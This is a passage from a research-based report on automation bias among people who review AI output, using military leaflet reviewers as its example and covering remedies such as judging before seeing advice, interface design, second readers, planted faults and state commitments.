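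Training also has a mixed record. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. They may still reduce it. In another of the flight-simulator experiments, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Lyell and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that the measures tested so far, including those meant to encourage checking, had been largely unsuccessful.

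Showing people specific mistakes has worked better in some experiments. In the study by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot that was always wrong became much less persuasive when participants learned the right answer after each conversation. General feedback about trust seems less useful. Romeo and Conti cite a 2025 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which feedback meant to calibrate people's trust did not help.

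Teaching reviewers about the subject may be more useful than teaching them about AI. In a study of 210 nurses and doctors assessing wounds, Kücking and colleagues found that those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with wrong advice. This may partly be because they were already more interested in wounds. But Dikmen and Burns found that non-experts relied less on wrong predictions when given knowledge of the subject. For the leaflet team, a day on the dialect of the conscripts' province might help more than a day on how language models work.

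### Judging before seeing the advice

Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which Agudo and colleagues varied whether people made their own judgement before or after seeing the AI's. People who saw the AI's suggestion first were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to make people stop and think: using this order, making them wait for the advice, and making them ask for it. They compared these with two simpler systems that gave an explanation or a statement of uncertainty, and with no AI at all. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with either kind of help. When it was wrong, those who had to stop and think followed it significantly less often, but they liked their systems less because using them took more effort. A headquarters that chooses software based on which version its staff prefer could easily choose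 the one that makes them less careful.

Judging before seeing the machine's advice has drawbacks. In a medical study by Cabitza and colleagues, showing the AI's advice first improved diagnostic accuracy, although wrong advice then had more influence. Doctors who judged first sometimes clung to their own answers, or later trusted the AI too much if it had agreed with them. The better order therefore depends on how often the machine is right and how much harm its mistakes do.

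Cao and colleagues found that people who had longer to look at a problem before seeing the AI's advice relied more on their own judgement, while those who had less time to decide afterwards stayed closer to the AI's answer. A commander who can give a reviewer only five minutes for a leaflet should therefore set aside some of that time before the reviewer opens the draft. The reviewer could use it to write down his own plan for the leaflet, though he could not do this for 200 replies a day.

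The aircraft experiments with the public and West Point cadets cannot show whether this order helps soldiers, because every participant answered before receiving advice.

### Explanations and screen design

Most experiments have found that explaining a machine's advice does little to help people catch its errors. Vered, Livni and colleagues tested this in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, using a game and a simulated radiology task. Explanations saved people time and often improved their accuracy, but did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it.

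One likely reason is that an explanation directs reviewers' attention to the information the machine used. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the AI. According to Romeo and Conti, the maps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists neglected the rest of the image. Similarly, software that explains why hunger is a good theme for a leaflet will not draw reviewers' attention to the captured cook's remark about rice.

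Talking with the machine can also make people more confident without good reason. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With it, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, the rise in confidence was unjustified. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias when its diagnostic advice was wrong.

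Screen design may matter more than the explanation. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports that automation bias is particularly strong where software encourages people to accept its output by default, without giving a reason or checking it independently. In their Georgetown study, Kahn and colleagues compared Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concluded that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

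A message team could therefore do without an "approve all" button and have the software display the original prisoner interview beside any claim based on it. Goddard and colleagues list a measure based on the same idea, supplying information instead of a recommendation. The reviewer could still ignore the interview, but he would no longer have to search another headquarters' files for it.

### A second reader, or more planted faults

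Two reviewers who each catch 80% of faults would together catch 96% if their mistakes were unrelated, because the second would catch 80% of what the first missed. But two officers from the same unit usually have similar gaps in their knowledge. If neither reads the local language, both will miss the insulting verb.

The research on pairs is discouraging. In a flight-simulator test by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews missed unannounced problems and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also concludes that automation bias affects both teams and individuals. A second reader is more likely to help if he knows something the first does not, receives the draft without the first reader's verdict, and can block its release himself.

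Planting faults might improve review as well as measure it, because the reviewer would keep finding mistakes. In the invented example, the new model produced two faulty drafts a day out of 200. Adding ten planted ones would make that 12 out of 210, or about 6%, slightly more than the old model's rate. They would take another half hour to read. If they restored the reviewer's catch rate to 80%, he would release 0.4 real faults a day instead of 1.4. His supervisor could also show him each planted fault he missed while he still remembered the draft.

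The case for planting faults is indirect, since it rests on the findings about steady machines and specific feedback. A reviewer might learn to recognise planted faults while still missing real ones, so the organisers would have to keep changing the planted ones, preferably by copying mistakes found too late in earlier drafts.

None of the remedies described here was tested on soldiers reviewing messages. Five of the 35 experiments in Romeo and Conti's review involved national security tasks, but their participants were not necessarily military. One of the five, the nine-country aircraft survey, tested the public. Kahn and colleagues describe their West Point results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but they did not test any way to make cadets more careful.

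Armed forces are well placed to fill this gap. Kahn argues that they could overtake companies in managing the risks of AI because they have great control over how their people train and work. A psychological operations battalion could randomly assign half its reviewers to form their own judgment before seeing a draft, plant the same errors in everyone's drafts, and compare how often each half catches them.

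### What states have promised

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, issued in 2023, says that states should train those who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias" (quoted by Kahn and colleagues). The declaration is not a treaty, but it refers to military AI capabilities in general, so its wording could cover software that drafts leaflets as well as software that recommends targets.

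The declaration therefore relies on training, which has a mixed record. A state could follow its wording by giving every reviewer a short course, without checking whether they then catch more errors.

In May 2025, government experts at the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons produced a provisional text that would have states "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". To detect this bias, a state would have to test its operators, for example by planting faults in the recommendations they review. But the text concerns weapons, so it would not apply to a surrender leaflet, whatever the outcome of the talks.

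The talks have not produced binding rules. In November 2026, states agreed to spend two more years developing a possible instrument, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend whether to make the instrument legally binding. The conference decides by consensus, so any state could block the wording on automation bias.

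A government could test its reviewers without waiting for the talks. In their Georgetown study, Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards to ensure that users understand a system. As part of such a standard, an armed force could require reviewers to catch a minimum share of planted faults, and retest them whenever the model changed.
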